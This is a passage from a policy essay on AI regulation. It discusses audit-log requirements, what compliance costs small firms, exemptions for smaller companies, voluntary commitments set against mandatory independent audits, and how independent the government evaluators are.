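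Insurers usually reward the controls they ask for with a lower premium, or by agreeing to insure the firm at all, rather than paying for them. In the earlier example, Claude Enterprise cost a ten-person firm $4,668 a year more than Team. That is probably more than most firms of that size pay for their entire cyber policy, so no discount could cover it. An insurer that required audit logs would in effect push such a firm onto the more expensive plan, as a legal duty would. The insurer would help more by accepting cheaper protection, such as an agent that can't email anyone outside an approved list.

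### The cost of rules, and who enforces them

Compliance costs fall hardest on small sellers, because much of the work is the same for any product. If testing, paperwork and legal advice cost $100,000 a year, a company with a million customers spends less than a cent per customer each month, while one with a thousand customers spends more than $8. Lawmakers often respond by exempting smaller companies. For instance, the draft federal Great American AI Act would apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

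Exempting small companies works for rules about catastrophic risks, since few of them train the most powerful models. It works less well for rules about audit logs, because a five-person software maker's product can leak a client's file just as a large company's can, and an exemption would leave its customers without protection.

Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Two weeks before the companies signed it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which had both campaigned over car safety, were among the groups that signed the letter.

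Anthropic has pitched a draft federal bill that would let AI developers pay the evaluators who conduct their mandatory audits, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to Politico reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators may still go easy on a company they hope will hire them again. The draft would also require evaluators to report any imminent serious risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, which would make it harder for a company to hide such a finding.

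The department would then need enough staff and independence to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release is only as strong as the capacity of the agency that runs it. It adds that, with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But staff at the department's AI testing centre recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Congress hasn't passed the SAFE AI Act, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of it would not apply until 18 months after it became law.

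A rule about what each plan includes would need much less expertise to enforce. An inspector could buy the cheapest plan, have an agent send an email, and look for it in the log. It would be harder to define "audit log" so that a provider couldn't meet the definition with a list of sign-ins.
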